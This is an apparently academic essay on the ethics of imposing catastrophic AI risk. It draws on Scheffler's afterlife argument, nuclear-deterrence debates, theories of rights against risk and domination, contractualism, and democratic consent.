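People can lose confidence in something that is as valuable as ever, so Scheffler separates three claims about the many things that he thinks depend on an afterlife:

- The *attitudinal dependency thesis* is that these things matter to people only while they are confident that others will live on.
- The *evaluative dependency thesis* is that these things are in fact valuable only if others do live on.
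- The *justificatory dependency thesis* is that people are justified in attaching importance to them only if others do live on.

A drug that made people in the infertile world believe, falsely, that humanity had a future would make them feel better, but before taking it they wouldn't expect it to make their work worthwhile again. Scheffler infers that people tacitly accept all three claims, though they could be mistaken about the last two. He thinks they would be right about cancer research but is less sure that a historian would be right to give up a study of Bulgarian military history.

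Some things matter regardless of humanity's future. Anyone in severe pain would still want it to stop, and Scheffler expects that friendship would keep much of its importance. He also considers the board game Monopoly, where a hotel matters only within the game, so the end of the world wouldn't make it matter any less.

Suppose the cancer researcher dies without hearing about the asteroid. If only attitudes depend on the afterlife, she has lost nothing. If the evaluative thesis is true, her work was worth less than she believed, even though she died content. Like Bao's supposed loss, this would be a loss to someone unaware of the danger. It is easier to defend because the disaster actually happens, so the argument doesn't require that risk be harmful in itself.

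### Whether despair would be justified

Harry Frankfurt thought Scheffler had exaggerated the damage. According to Oxford University Press's study questions on *How the Afterlife Matters*, Frankfurt's reply in the book, he holds that people value music, friendship and creative activity partly for their own sake. He argues that painting pictures and writing novels would keep their importance without an afterlife, and that people would probably respond to the end of humanity in different ways.

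The lectures contain a partial answer. Scheffler grants that individuals would differ, but suggests that people's idea of a good life assumes that each life belongs to a chain of generations. He thinks that without that chain, nobody can be sure that reading a novel or eating an excellent meal would be as rewarding. This is a reason to be less certain of Frankfurt's view, but it falls well short of refuting it.

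In her reply, *The Significance of Doomsday*, Susan Wolf asks whether people would be right to despair. The last generation could still comfort and look after one another, and she thinks this might in time revive their interest in other things. She also presses a problem that Scheffler himself raises, using a scene from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*. Nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. But if extinction in the far future doesn't make homework pointless, it isn't obvious why extinction next century should, so people may have less reason to despair over a near end than Scheffler supposes.

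Scheffler thinks people need humanity to last for a healthy and indefinitely long period after their deaths, but don't need it to last forever. He isn't sure they have a reason for this distinction, and suspects they don't know how to fit billions of years into their thinking. That would explain why they stay calm about humanity's eventual end, but it wouldn't show that their calm is justified.

The timing of humanity's end matters for some projects because the good they do depends on how long people benefit from them. A cancer cure that saves lives for ten thousand years does an enormous amount of good even if humanity then dies out, while one that saves lives for thirty days does very little. The same reasoning applies to flood defences. It works less well for a historian's research or for playing the cello, where it is unclear how much each additional century of human existence adds.

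In a Boston Review review of Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston compared the dependence of each generation on the next to a Ponzi scheme. If people's lives had value only because their successors' lives did, the last generation's lives would have none, and neither would the lives of the generation before, and so on back to the present. Scheffler's view avoids a total collapse because he makes exceptions for friendship and relief from pain, which would be worth having even in the final generation.

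*Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (Timmerman 2018) distinguishes how people would react to news that humanity will end from how they ought to react. Timmerman argues that people might find enough other meaningful projects to make up for those spoiled by humanity's end. If so, their lives as a whole need not be worse, although it could still be appropriate to lament that nobody would come after them.

Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, agrees with Scheffler that people can reasonably care a great deal about future strangers, but gives a different reason. He bases this concern on people's attachment to humanity's future, not on their contribution to it. On this view, even someone with no long-term projects would have a stake in what happens after her death.

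In a note, Scheffler considers whether those who come after us have to be human. He thinks that if a new species of nonhuman persons replaced humanity, their existence might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. But he doubts it would seem as good as the survival of human beings. He doesn't discuss AI there. Anyone who hoped that intelligent machines would carry on after a catastrophe would have to answer the same doubts and also show that the machines were persons.

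### From certainty to a chance

The end is certain in both of Scheffler's cases, but Hubinger put the chance of AI causing it within a decade at more than 10 percent. The simplest way to extend the argument to uncertain cases is to reduce the value of each project in proportion to the risk. Suppose the cancer researcher thinks her work has a 5 percent chance of leading to a cure. A 10 percent chance that humanity will end before anyone can use it lowers that to 4.5 percent, and a 1 percent chance lowers it to 4.95 percent. Someone willing to spend her career on a 5 percent chance is unlikely to give up because it falls to 4.5 percent.

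A risk that recurs every year is more serious than a single risk of the same size, and the years after a person's own death matter too. If someone has forty years to live and the risk is 1 percent a year, humanity has only about a 24 percent chance of lasting a century beyond her death. At 10 percent a year, it has about a 1.5 percent chance of outlasting her at all, and if she believed that figure, she would be close to Scheffler's doomsday case. Without a stated period, "a 10 percent risk" could mean one that hardly affects a career in medical research or one that makes it nearly pointless.

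Proportional reduction may miss part of what Scheffler has in mind, though. He often writes that people take humanity's survival for granted, and taking something for granted may not come in degrees. A 10 percent chance of extinction might be enough to stop people from taking survival for granted, much as a small doubt about a friend's loyalty can change a friendship.

Scheffler's own example counts against this reading. He says he knows that human life could come to a sudden and catastrophic end at any time, but he normally takes its survival for granted anyway. He doesn't say how probable he thinks such an end is, but evidently people can know about the possibility and keep their confidence. In the novel, too, despair follows the belief that the infertility is irreversible, while the government still hopes it is temporary. Confidence would presumably fail at some higher probability, but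 neither of Scheffler's cases shows where.

The evaluative thesis has a different problem. It makes the worth of present activities depend on whether humanity *actually* survives. If humanity does survive, those activities were as valuable as they seemed, however great the danger was, so the thesis implies no loss. That leaves the attitudinal thesis, which implies a loss only for people whose confidence the danger has shaken, and so not for Lena, who has never thought about AI.

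To show that Lena has lost something, someone would have to argue that her activities need humanity's survival to be *secure*, and that surviving by luck isn't enough. Scheffler doesn't defend this claim, and Bowen's objection would apply again, since people seem to want humanity's survival to be likely only because they want humanity to survive.

People can also try to reduce a risk, whereas nobody can deflect the asteroid in Scheffler's scenario. Scheffler thinks it fortunate that humanity's survival is partly under human control, and he mentions climate change and nuclear proliferation as problems that people can work on. Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction, and that her work might reduce it, may find her life more worthwhile than before. So we can't estimate the effect of a smaller probability of extinction by scaling down the general apathy Scheffler predicts.

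### Living with the bomb

Nuclear weapons had already led people to think of extinction as a constant possibility. The German philosopher Günther Anders wrote in Dissent (1956) that "all men are mortal" had given way to the idea that mankind as a whole can be exterminated. He wrote that people now survived only "until further orders".

He developed the idea in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, an essay from the late 1950s. He wrote that people, who could always be killed one at a time, could now all be killed together, which made them "more mortal" than their ancestors. Their extinction, he argued, would destroy not only the future but also the past, because nobody would be left to remember it.

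According to Anders, people fail to take this in because they can make more than they can imagine. A person can repent of one murder and perhaps picture ten, but can help kill a hundred thousand without difficulty. He thought his contemporaries were unable to fear, partly because they had come to regard the bomb as the business of politicians and soldiers. He rejected the cliché that they lived in an age of fear, and told his readers to have the courage to be afraid.

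He also denied that disarmament would end the danger. Even if governments destroyed every bomb, people would still know how to build one. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) describes his view that preventing nuclear war is a daily task that will never be finished.

Anders holds that the possibility of extinction changes the human condition, whatever its probability. He therefore doesn't need to say how likely extinction must be, but his argument is hard to apply to AI. If the mere possibility is the loss, nuclear weapons already caused it in the last century, and AI developers can't cause it again. They can only make extinction more likely, and calling that a further loss requires an argument about degrees of risk, which Anders doesn't supply. Much of what he describes, including the death of the past, would also happen only if there were a nuclear war.

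*The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982) comes closer to saying that the danger damages people now. Schell, an American journalist, was struck that hundreds of millions of people acknowledged an immediate threat to their existence and did nothing about it. He observed that people can choose whether to think about a nuclear holocaust because it is a "prospective rather than a present calamity". Those who think about it feel sick, while those who put it out of their minds feel well, but he considered this well-being a kind of sickness too because it rests on denial. He did not scorn the denial, which he thought might come partly from a love of life.

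If distress and calm are both symptoms, however, nothing about how people feel could count against the diagnosis. Schell can answer that a society that ignores a mortal danger is functioning badly, whatever its members feel. That is true, but the fault is its failure to act, which it could correct by taking sensible precautions, even if some of the danger remained.

Later in the book he imagines a substance that sterilises everyone in the world but does them no other harm, so that the species dies out without any life being shortened. He used this example, written ten years before James published her novel, to separate the deaths of billions of people from the loss of all future generations. He also held that the mere risk of extinction is different in kind from any other risk. That claim is about how much weight the risk should carry in a decision, and it could be true even if the risk harms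 no one today.

### Hostages who lead normal lives

A few years before Schell's book, Walzer (1977) considered the same public in *Just and Unjust Wars* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He was responding to an analogy by the theologian Paul Ramsey, who imagined a holiday weekend when nobody died on the roads because every driver had discovered a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be an intolerable way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly, and that nuclear deterrence treated civilians like the babies.

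Walzer agreed with Paul Ramsey that deterrence uses American and Russian civilians as a mere means of preventing war. But he thought the babies tied to car bumpers in Ramsey's analogy would probably be traumatised for life, while the civilians were "hostages who lead normal lives". Modern weapons allow a government to threaten people without capturing them, so the threat neither injures nor confines them, and most don't notice it. The psychologist Erich Fromm predicted that constant danger would make people frightened and callous and turn them into barbarians. Walzer knew of no evidence for this, although surveys and clinical studies of nuclear fear are relevant to Fromm's prediction.

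Walzer's observation is a problem for the view that a possibility of extinction makes people's lives meaningless. It doesn't refute Scheffler, because Walzer adds that people didn't believe the threat would ever be carried out. They still had confidence in the future, so their behaviour is little evidence of how they would live without it. It does suggest that a society can face a real danger of destruction for decades before it loses that confidence.

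Walzer condemned nuclear deterrence even though the threat injured no one. He argued that it would likewise be immoral for the police to deter murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family, even if they never had to carry out the threat. He conceded, though, that there might be no other practical way to cope with the nuclear danger. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka found it paradoxical that an apparently evil intention to retaliate might prevent serious offences "without actually harming anyone".

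Steven Lee took the word "hostage" more literally in *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1985). He argued that deterrence is a form of hostage-holding because a government threatens innocent people, without their consent, to control what someone else does. A kidnapper who treats his captives kindly and lets them go unhurt has still used them in this way. If Lee is right, a government cannot defend deterrence by pointing out that the civilians it threatens live normal lives.

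His argument doesn't carry over directly to AI developers. A nuclear state wants its adversary to know that civilians are in danger, because that danger makes deterrence work. A developer gains nothing from the danger and would gladly sell the same system without it. If it wrongs the people it exposes, the reason must be something other than hostage-holding, such as the size of the risk or the fact that nobody asked them.

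## The view that exposure is a wrong and not a harm

People can have a complaint before they have lost anything. Rowe describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. On several plausible views Beth has wronged Adam, but Rowe thinks she hasn't harmed him. If he is right, Lena, who is at risk from AI and never thinks about it, may have lost nothing and still have a complaint against whoever put her at risk. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what those people owed her, and why ordinary drivers and cooks, who also put her at some risk, don't wrong her in the same way every day.

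### A right not to be put at risk

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson raised the problem in her essay "Imposing Risks" (1985). She imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She thinks that she ought not to have caused the death, but that she was permitted to turn on the stove. These claims are hard to reconcile, because she caused the death by turning on the stove.

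If people have only a right not to be harmed by others, whether someone has infringed it depends entirely on results. A careful cook whose stove kills a neighbour has infringed it, but a drunk driver who misses everyone has not. That right would also give no one grounds to complain about a dangerous AI system that happened to cause no catastrophe.

Many philosophers therefore also accept a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, introduces this right with a game of Russian roulette like the one in Bowen's example, in which the victim sleeps through the game unharmed. No amount of pleasure could justify the game, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could punish it. Smith treats these as signs that an act infringes someone's rights. Since the victim was not injured, the right infringed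 seems to be one against the risk itself. Bowen's right against near misses is closely related.

It is less clear whether the right not to be harmed includes a right not to be put at risk. A right not to be harmed would protect you poorly if it let other people risk your life whenever no harm resulted. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, agrees that a person's right not to be killed forbids some acts that might kill her. But he thinks it can't forbid all of them, because then nobody could drive in her town.

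### Kant's lawless neighbour

Immanuel Kant thought one person could wrong another without doing anything to him. In a footnote to "Perpetual Peace" (1795), he accepts the common belief that I may act against someone only after he has actively injured me, but only for people who live under the same laws, because the authority over them both gives each the security he needs. A neighbour who shares no law with me takes that security away. He wrongs me by this condition alone, since he is a constant threat to me even if he never attacks. Kant concludes that I may require him either to join me under a common law or to move away.

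Hobbes had described the same situation as a condition of war and stressed how miserable it was. Kant's complaint is that I have nothing to rely on except my neighbour's gentleness, even if he is gentle. The complaint doesn't depend on misery, or on how likely he is to attack.

The argument fits a company and its fellow citizens poorly, because they share a legal order, even if its rules on AI are thin. It fits better across borders. A farmer in Kenya and a laboratory in California have no common authority that could stop a dangerous release, and neither can avoid the other by moving away when the danger is worldwide. But on Kant's account, two people in a state of nature wrong each other equally, and the remedy is for both to accept common laws. People who object to AI companies usually think the companies have done something to the public that the public hasn't done to them.

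### Power over other people's safety

Philip Pettit's *republican* theory of freedom builds on an idea similar to Kant's. It holds that a person is free in a choice only if nobody else has uncontrolled power to interfere with it. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants. Nobody interferes with him, but the master could start tomorrow, so the man isn't free. Pettit calls living under such power *domination*. The power is arbitrary, in his terms, when its holder can use it for no reason beyond his own wishes and without significant penalty.

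Maheshwari (2021) concluded that the Harm View works only for risks with harmful consequences, such as distress. That leaves open what is wrong with a risk that has no such consequences. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) answer that imposing a risk on someone can be a way of dominating them.

The argument begins with two news stories. In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving cars, throwing rocks at them and waving guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them into offices without telling them that people with the coronavirus had been there. Amazon had informed and protected its technical and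 financial staff. Ms Carrion, a cleaner at Citigroup in a similar position, said that she wouldn't have gone to work had she known. She didn't catch the virus, and the cars never injured the boy.

Maheshwari and Nyholm find three features in these cases. The first is a difference in power, since Ms Carrion could not expose her employers to infection in return without risking her job. The second is dependency, meaning that the person at risk can't easily leave. Someone learning to swim also depends on her coach, who may expose her to some danger, but she can find another coach. The third is that the power is arbitrary, because the people at risk don't control how others use it. The difference in power is typical rather than essential, because Maheshwari and Nyholm also say that two drunk drivers on the same road dominate each other.

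By the same reasoning, AI developers don't escape the charge by sharing the danger. Dependency is also almost complete, since a person can leave a job or a town but can't escape human extinction.

In other respects the comparison with a master is weaker. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe how people under arbitrary power ingratiate themselves with whoever holds it, or go to great lengths to avoid him. Hardly anyone flatters an AI company in the hope of surviving. A master can also choose whom to hurt, while a company that releases a system it can't control decides only whether to expose everyone to the risk. A drunk driver is in much the same position, so Maheshwari and Nyholm would probably say that this much control is enough.

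They also face the objection that employers already have a great deal of power over their cleaners, so perhaps that relationship is the wrong, and sending Ms Carrion into an infected office is only a symptom of it. They reply that domination comes in degrees and covers different parts of life. An employer who already controls a cleaner's hours gains a new kind of power over her if he can also decide whether she stays healthy. AI is a clearer test of their view than either of their cases, since most exposed people have no earlier relationship with the developers. If a developer has power over these people, that power comes from being able to put them at risk.

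Whether Lena has a complaint on this account may depend on whether it requires awareness. The historian Quentin Skinner, whom Maheshwari and Nyholm quote, writes that our *awareness* of living at someone else's mercy restricts our freedom. On that version Omar, who fears AI, has a complaint, and Lena may not. Pettit's version needs no awareness, and Maheshwari and Nyholm say that the domination persists whatever the psychological effects. An infant is harder to include because Pettit intends his theory for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore allow that risks to children may be wrong for another reason, such as a failure of care.

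They call domination a "moral harm", but they place their account among those that explain the wrong of imposing risk apart from its effects on welfare, so in the terms used here it is a wrong. Someone who counts freedom from other people's power among a person's basic interests could reply that domination is also a harm, in which case Lena would have lost something after all. The claim that exposure is a wrong *and not a harm* therefore depends on not counting this kind of freedom as part of well-being.

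### Depending on whoever decides about an AI system

*Ethical risk for AI*, by Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), applies the idea to AI systems in general. For any risk, they ask who decides on it, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. The same people may have all three roles, as when someone goes climbing alone. Problems tend to arise when different people have different roles. If a company decides on a risk and profits from it while others are exposed to it, the company has less reason to be careful.

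Their main example is a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi. The passengers depend on the developer for their safety, but they chose to get in, and the developer is accountable to them, so it doesn't dominate them. A pedestrian on the same street made no such choice. Her only way to keep the cars off her road is to campaign for a ban, and only traffic law limits the developer's decisions about how they drive. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the developer does dominate her, even though she might face the same chance of injury as a passenger.

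Customers of AI companies are in the same position as everyone else when it comes to catastrophic AI harm. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot has agreed to use a product, but it would be a stretch to say that she has agreed to the risk of extinction. She also can't avoid that risk by refusing to subscribe.

Douglas and colleagues think that laws and a developer's own responsibilities can keep dependence from turning into domination. Their example is an AI system that designs attachments for surgical robots. Surgeons and patients depend on its developer, but the developer has to reduce the risks and answer for how well the designs work. If the developer neglects these duties, the relationship becomes one of domination.

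The appeal to responsibilities is the weaker half of this, because the kind master may take his responsibilities seriously. Douglas and colleagues borrow the political theorist Frank Lovett's definition, on which power is arbitrary unless effective rules, procedures or goals constrain it from outside. A duty that the developer alone interprets and enforces doesn't meet that standard. Duties that a regulator or a court enforces can meet it, at least for surgical tools, where somebody can investigate a failure and punish whoever caused it. Ordinary safety law relies heavily on this kind of accountability after the event, but nobody could investigate an extinction afterwards. Accountability could restrain people from taking that risk only if reckless steps were punished before disaster struck.

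### Why a safer system would not be enough

If arbitrary power is the wrong, the remedy is to give the people at risk some control over it. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving them a role in deciding what risks they face, a way to contest those decisions, and institutions that can check the decision-makers. Money is a poor substitute, because a resident of Chandler who received a cheque after each near miss would still have no say in whether the cars came back.

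Lowering the probability of harm doesn't give people control over the risk either. Republican theorists hold that the kind master dominates even if he is very unlikely to interfere. Suppose an AI company cuts the chance that its next system causes a catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Everyone is safer and has good reason to be glad. But if the company lowered the risk for its own reasons and could raise it again next year, the public depends on its goodwill as much as before.

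On this account, people can also face a large risk without being dominated, if they accept it voluntarily and keep control over it. A public that knowingly voted for a 20 percent chance of extinction might be making a dreadful mistake, but the account would give no grounds for objecting, except perhaps on behalf of those who had no vote. So control can't be the only thing that matters, and a person may want both a safer system and a say in whether anybody releases it.

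This account also implies that the wrong can exist before anyone is exposed to risk. A company that could release a dangerous system whenever it liked, but held back out of decency, would have put nobody at risk so far, yet it would already hold arbitrary power over everyone. The account gives exposed people a present complaint about who decides, which they would have even if the company decided well.

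### Almost every act imposes some risk

Every theory in this family has difficulty with the small risks that ordinary activities impose on other people. In Smith's example, a man makes toast, and there is perhaps a one-in-billions chance that his toaster starts a fire in which his neighbour dies. If the neighbour has a right against any risk whatever, the man infringes that right by making toast.

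One might say that only risks above some threshold infringe a right. In one of Smith's two objections to this view, the threshold is one in 500,000, and a man picks one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet, and fires it at a sleeping person's head for fun. The chance of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but it still seems that no amount of fun could justify the act.

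The other difficulty, from the philosopher David McCarthy, concerns the number of people at risk. A man can dump poison in a pond, where it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between these two risks, only dumping the poison in the pond infringes anyone's rights, yet dumping it in the river is much more likely to harm somebody. The chance that it harms at least one person downstream is about 63 percent if the risks are independent (Smith gives 64).

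Hansson adds an older objection from Robert Nozick. Traditional theories of rights hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they set no minimum size for a harm that is certain. It is hard to see how they could set a minimum probability for a harm that is uncertain.

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), McCarthy gives up the threshold. He holds that every risk infringes a right, but that infringing a right is sometimes permissible. For example, I may take someone else's drug without asking if I need it at once to save my life and there is no time to ask. Making toast would likewise be permissible because the reasons for it outweigh the burden on the neighbour. Critics object that a right doesn't protect much if wanting toast is enough to override it.

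McCarthy also needs to explain why making toast is permissible and playing the game with 100,000 revolvers is not. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, he says that the man with the revolver intends to impose a risk and the man with the toaster doesn't. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken and who plays the revolver game because somebody has promised him a slice of toast. This man has no wish to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly any better than the first player's.

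This reply matters for AI because developers often say, no doubt truthfully, that they don't want anyone to come to harm. If Smith is right, that doesn't settle much, because what a person is willing to risk, and for what, can matter nearly as much as what he intends. The comparison isn't quite fair to developers, though, since the benefits they can offer are greater than the slice of toast in the example.

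Smith proposes distinguishing two kinds of risk, one based on probability and the other on what is normal. Roughly, a toaster would have to malfunction badly to kill a neighbour, while a revolver that by chance fires its only bullet is working as it should. Applying this to AI would mean asking whether a catastrophe would require a freak fault or could come from a system trained and used in the ordinary way. Researchers disagree about that as much as they do about the probability.

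Maheshwari and Nyholm face the same difficulty with drivers and frisbee players, who endanger others without asking them. They reply that such risks may involve some domination but that the benefits often outweigh it. But elsewhere in the article they say that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. These claims can't both be fully right. If benefits can outweigh domination on the roads, an AI company may argue that medical discoveries outweigh it too. The account therefore needs a further rule for deciding when benefits outweigh domination.

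### Fair exchanges of risk

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, he holds that others may expose a person to a risk if and only if the risk is part of a shared social practice of risk-taking from which she herself benefits. Driving is acceptable on this rule because we each benefit from being able to drive, and making toast is easily acceptable for the same reason. A system that let people play Russian roulette on one another would not be, because nobody would benefit from it.

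The rule differs from a calculation of total benefit because it applies to each exposed person separately. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole may gain more than it loses, but that total does not show that the people next door carry the entire health risk and receive a small share of the money.

Drivers impose similar risks on one another, but hardly any of the people exposed to catastrophic AI harm could impose a comparable risk on a developer, and few would want to. They might receive a share of the benefits in return. A patient with an incurable disease could gain a great deal, while someone who loses their job and never gets better medical care might gain nothing. Under Hansson's rule, the second person has a complaint even if the world as a whole gains far more than it loses. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that a system that benefits everyone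 is still unacceptable if it involves domination.

The kind of benefit may matter as well as who gets it. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, compares two people who drive a little dangerously past pedestrians. One is rushing an injured stranger to hospital to save him from chronic pain, and the other only wants to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson finds the first drive right and the second unjustifiable. If that is correct, curing diseases can justify more risk from an AI system than making good films can.

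### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. In T. M. Scanlon's version, one compares individuals' objections one by one and never adds them up. Rahul Kumar, whose work Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, applies this view to a drunk driver. Other people are entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits, and the drunk driver wrongs them by failing to do so, even if he hits nobody. But this doesn't establish where the limits are.

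Contractualists disagree about when to assess the objections. On an *ex ante* test, each person considers her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a small chance of death supports only a weak objection. On an *ex post* test, one considers how people will actually end up, and someone who is going to die has a very strong objection even if nobody yet knows who it will be. The difference shows up in three ways of endangering a million people:

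| How people would die | Each person's chance of dying | Chance that anyone dies | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs a separate risk | 1 in a million | 63% | 1 |
| One of them, picked at random, is sure to die | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 |
| All die together or nobody does | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The *ex ante* test treats these cases alike and would allow all of them in return for a modest benefit to everyone. The *ex post* test counts strongly against an activity when somebody is sure to die, because no single person's modest benefit compares with a death. Taken strictly, it would also forbid road traffic and air travel, which are sure to kill somebody. One way to soften the test is to permit the activity and compensate the victims. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what contractualists should say we owe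 to people who suffer severe harm from highly beneficial activities.

When either everyone dies together or nobody does, as with extinction by AI, the most natural version of the *ex post* test also reduces the objection to one in a million, because there will very probably be no victim. Switching to that test therefore doesn't strengthen anyone's complaint about extinction, though it would strengthen complaints about a system that was nearly sure to kill a few people somewhere. Contractualists don't add objections together, so an objection that eight billion people share is no stronger than the same objection from one. They don't add up people's benefits either, so a developer can't appeal to the total good it does. Many readers will still think that a theory which ignores the number of people at risk is a poor guide to catastrophes.

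Hansson has a more basic doubt about contract theories, which rely on what people would agree to in some imagined situation. People who think carefully about risk still use different rules. A cautious person might refuse a gamble with her life that a bolder person would take for a good enough prize. If the theory assumes that everyone reasons in the same way, that assumption already determines the answer, so the contract adds nothing.

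### Fried's challenge

The legal scholar Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, thinks that all such theories fail for the same reason. Their proponents condemn anyone who harms others by breaching a duty of care, but rarely specify which risks the duty permits. When they do, she argues, their answer turns out to be a form of cost-benefit analysis, in which an act is acceptable if its expected benefits to everybody exceed its expected costs. She calls that analysis "the only game in town" for setting standards for useful but dangerous activities.

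Fried attributes the failure partly to confusing two questions: which risks to permit and who should pay when things go wrong. A government might allow a factory to operate and also make it compensate anyone it injures, or ban it without compensating anyone. She also argues that imposing a risk and imposing a harm are the same conduct, viewed before and after the result is known.

She also has a point about the examples. Everybody agrees that the world would be better off without Russian roulette, so a strong reaction against it is weak evidence about useful activities that can't be made perfectly safe. She makes this complaint about the rescue cases that moral philosophers like, in which the victims are known and the outcome is certain, but it applies equally to the sleeping victim and the revolver. Much of the confidence that exposure to AI is a wrong may come from examples in which the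 risky act has no benefit.

Cost-benefit analysis also gives answers that are hard to accept in some cases. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Venting the gas would kill ten people on average, so under cost-benefit analysis he should send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse because of what it would do to one man. This shows that something besides the expected number of deaths can matter, though it doesn't give us a general rule. The Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book credits him with an original account of when people may impose deadly risks on others, so the field isn't quite as empty as Fried says.

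Her challenge also leaves room for the domination account. She sets aside theories that use a procedure to settle what is permissible, and says that they do offer a clear alternative. The domination account is one of these theories, because it makes permissibility depend on whether the people at risk control the decision. It doesn't need a verdict on whether 1 percent is too much, because those people decide that. They will still need some way of deciding, and may well end up comparing costs with benefits.

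Her point about timing doesn't weaken the view that exposure can be a wrong, either. If a careless release is the same conduct whether or not a catastrophe follows, then a company whose careless release led to no catastrophe still did wrong on the day of the release.

### Whose consent would count

The simplest way to give people control over a risk is to ask their permission. In medicine, a doctor has to explain an operation and may not go ahead if the patient refuses. Hansson thinks this can't work for risks that affect many people at once. If everyone had a veto, anyone could stop others from driving through their town or heating a house with coal, and a single objector could block any large project. He calls the result a "society of stalemates". But without a veto, he argues, an objector has no way to opt out, and nobody should call the arrangement informed consent.

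Informed consent also gives people only the choice to accept or refuse a finished proposal. That is acceptable for a patient, who can look for another doctor. But a public that could only accept or refuse a completed AI system would have had no part in deciding what kind of system to build, or whether a safer one would have been enough.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, accepts Hansson's dilemma but thinks that AI developers still need the population's collective consent, given through democratic means, even though individual consent is impossible. He thinks that going ahead without it looks like an injustice against everybody, even if no catastrophe came, because the companies' plans, if they succeed, would upset the labour market and change every part of society. Proper consent would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who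 understood it, and he saw neither in August 2025.

Collective consent accepts one side of the dilemma, since people who vote against a project will still have to live with it. The domination account can explain why this may be acceptable. In Pettit's political theory, citizens are entitled to an equal share in controlling what the government does, but not to an individual veto. Someone who loses a fair vote is not dominated, provided she can keep arguing and might win next time.

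A company can reply that elected governments already permit its work. Legislatures could forbid it, and voters can replace legislators who don't. No country held an election on whether to allow cars or antibiotics, and few people think their inventors wronged the public as a result. If every technology needed approval from an informed electorate after a campaign devoted to it, almost none would have been allowed.

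This reply is serious, and the Arizona case shows both its force and its limits. The state had allowed the self-driving cars, and companies had moved their tests there from places such as California because Arizona's rules were looser. Maheshwari and Nyholm still count the residents as dominated, because no law required anyone to consult them and the officials who approved the tests shut them out just as the companies did. Yet those residents could vote for the state's government. If that wasn't enough control, Maheshwari and Nyholm need to explain what would be, but they leave open how to design a process that provides it.

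However, a legislature that has examined a danger and decided to allow it differs from one that has not considered it, because only the first has exercised any control on the voters' behalf. The difference matters less with most technologies, because people can watch what happens and change the rules. Voters who had never approved of cars could demand speed limits and seat belts once they saw the accidents. They could learn from smaller AI accidents in the same way, but not from an extinction, so they can have a say over that risk only beforehand.

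An elected government's permission also covers only the people it answers to. The Kenyan farmer has no vote in California or Washington, and from his point of view, one foreign body has allowed another to put him at risk. Consent on his behalf would require an agreement between states, and it would mean little unless his own government answered to him.

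## Evidence on how people live under the threat of catastrophe

Walzer remarked that civilians under nuclear deterrence were hostages who led normal lives. This is partly a factual claim, and researchers have collected evidence about it. The evidence matters most if Herington is right that a danger makes people worse off only through what they believe and feel, because how much worse off they are now would then depend on how many are afraid and what the fear does to them.

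Surveys of "fear" variously measure worry, distress and impairment. Someone who tells a pollster that she worries about human extinction may rarely think about it otherwise. Distress involves symptoms such as anxiety, low mood or poor sleep. Impairment means working, studying, planning or looking after people less well than one otherwise would. A high figure for worry is therefore weak evidence of how many people are distressed or impaired.

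### The threat of nuclear war

During the cold war, researchers in Finland, the United States, the Soviet Union and elsewhere surveyed teenagers about nuclear war. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004), in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, report that these surveys found that fear of war was common, especially among girls. Several studies also found more distress among the teenagers who were most afraid, but they measured fear and distress at the same time, so they couldn't show which came first. One researcher, however, argued that worrying about nuclear war went with good mental health.

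Poikolainen and colleagues studied fear of nuclear war and later mental health by following Finnish high school pupils for five years. At ten schools, 1,493 pupils with an average age of just under 17 answered a questionnaire in the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991. It asked how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Just under half agreed to take part in a follow-up, and 92 percent of those replied in 1995. The second questionnaire included the General Health Questionnaire, which covers strain, depression, sleeplessness from anxiety and inability to cope. The researchers treated a score of 5 or more as a sign of a common mental disorder. They excluded anyone who had used mental health services by 1991, which left 626 people to analyse.

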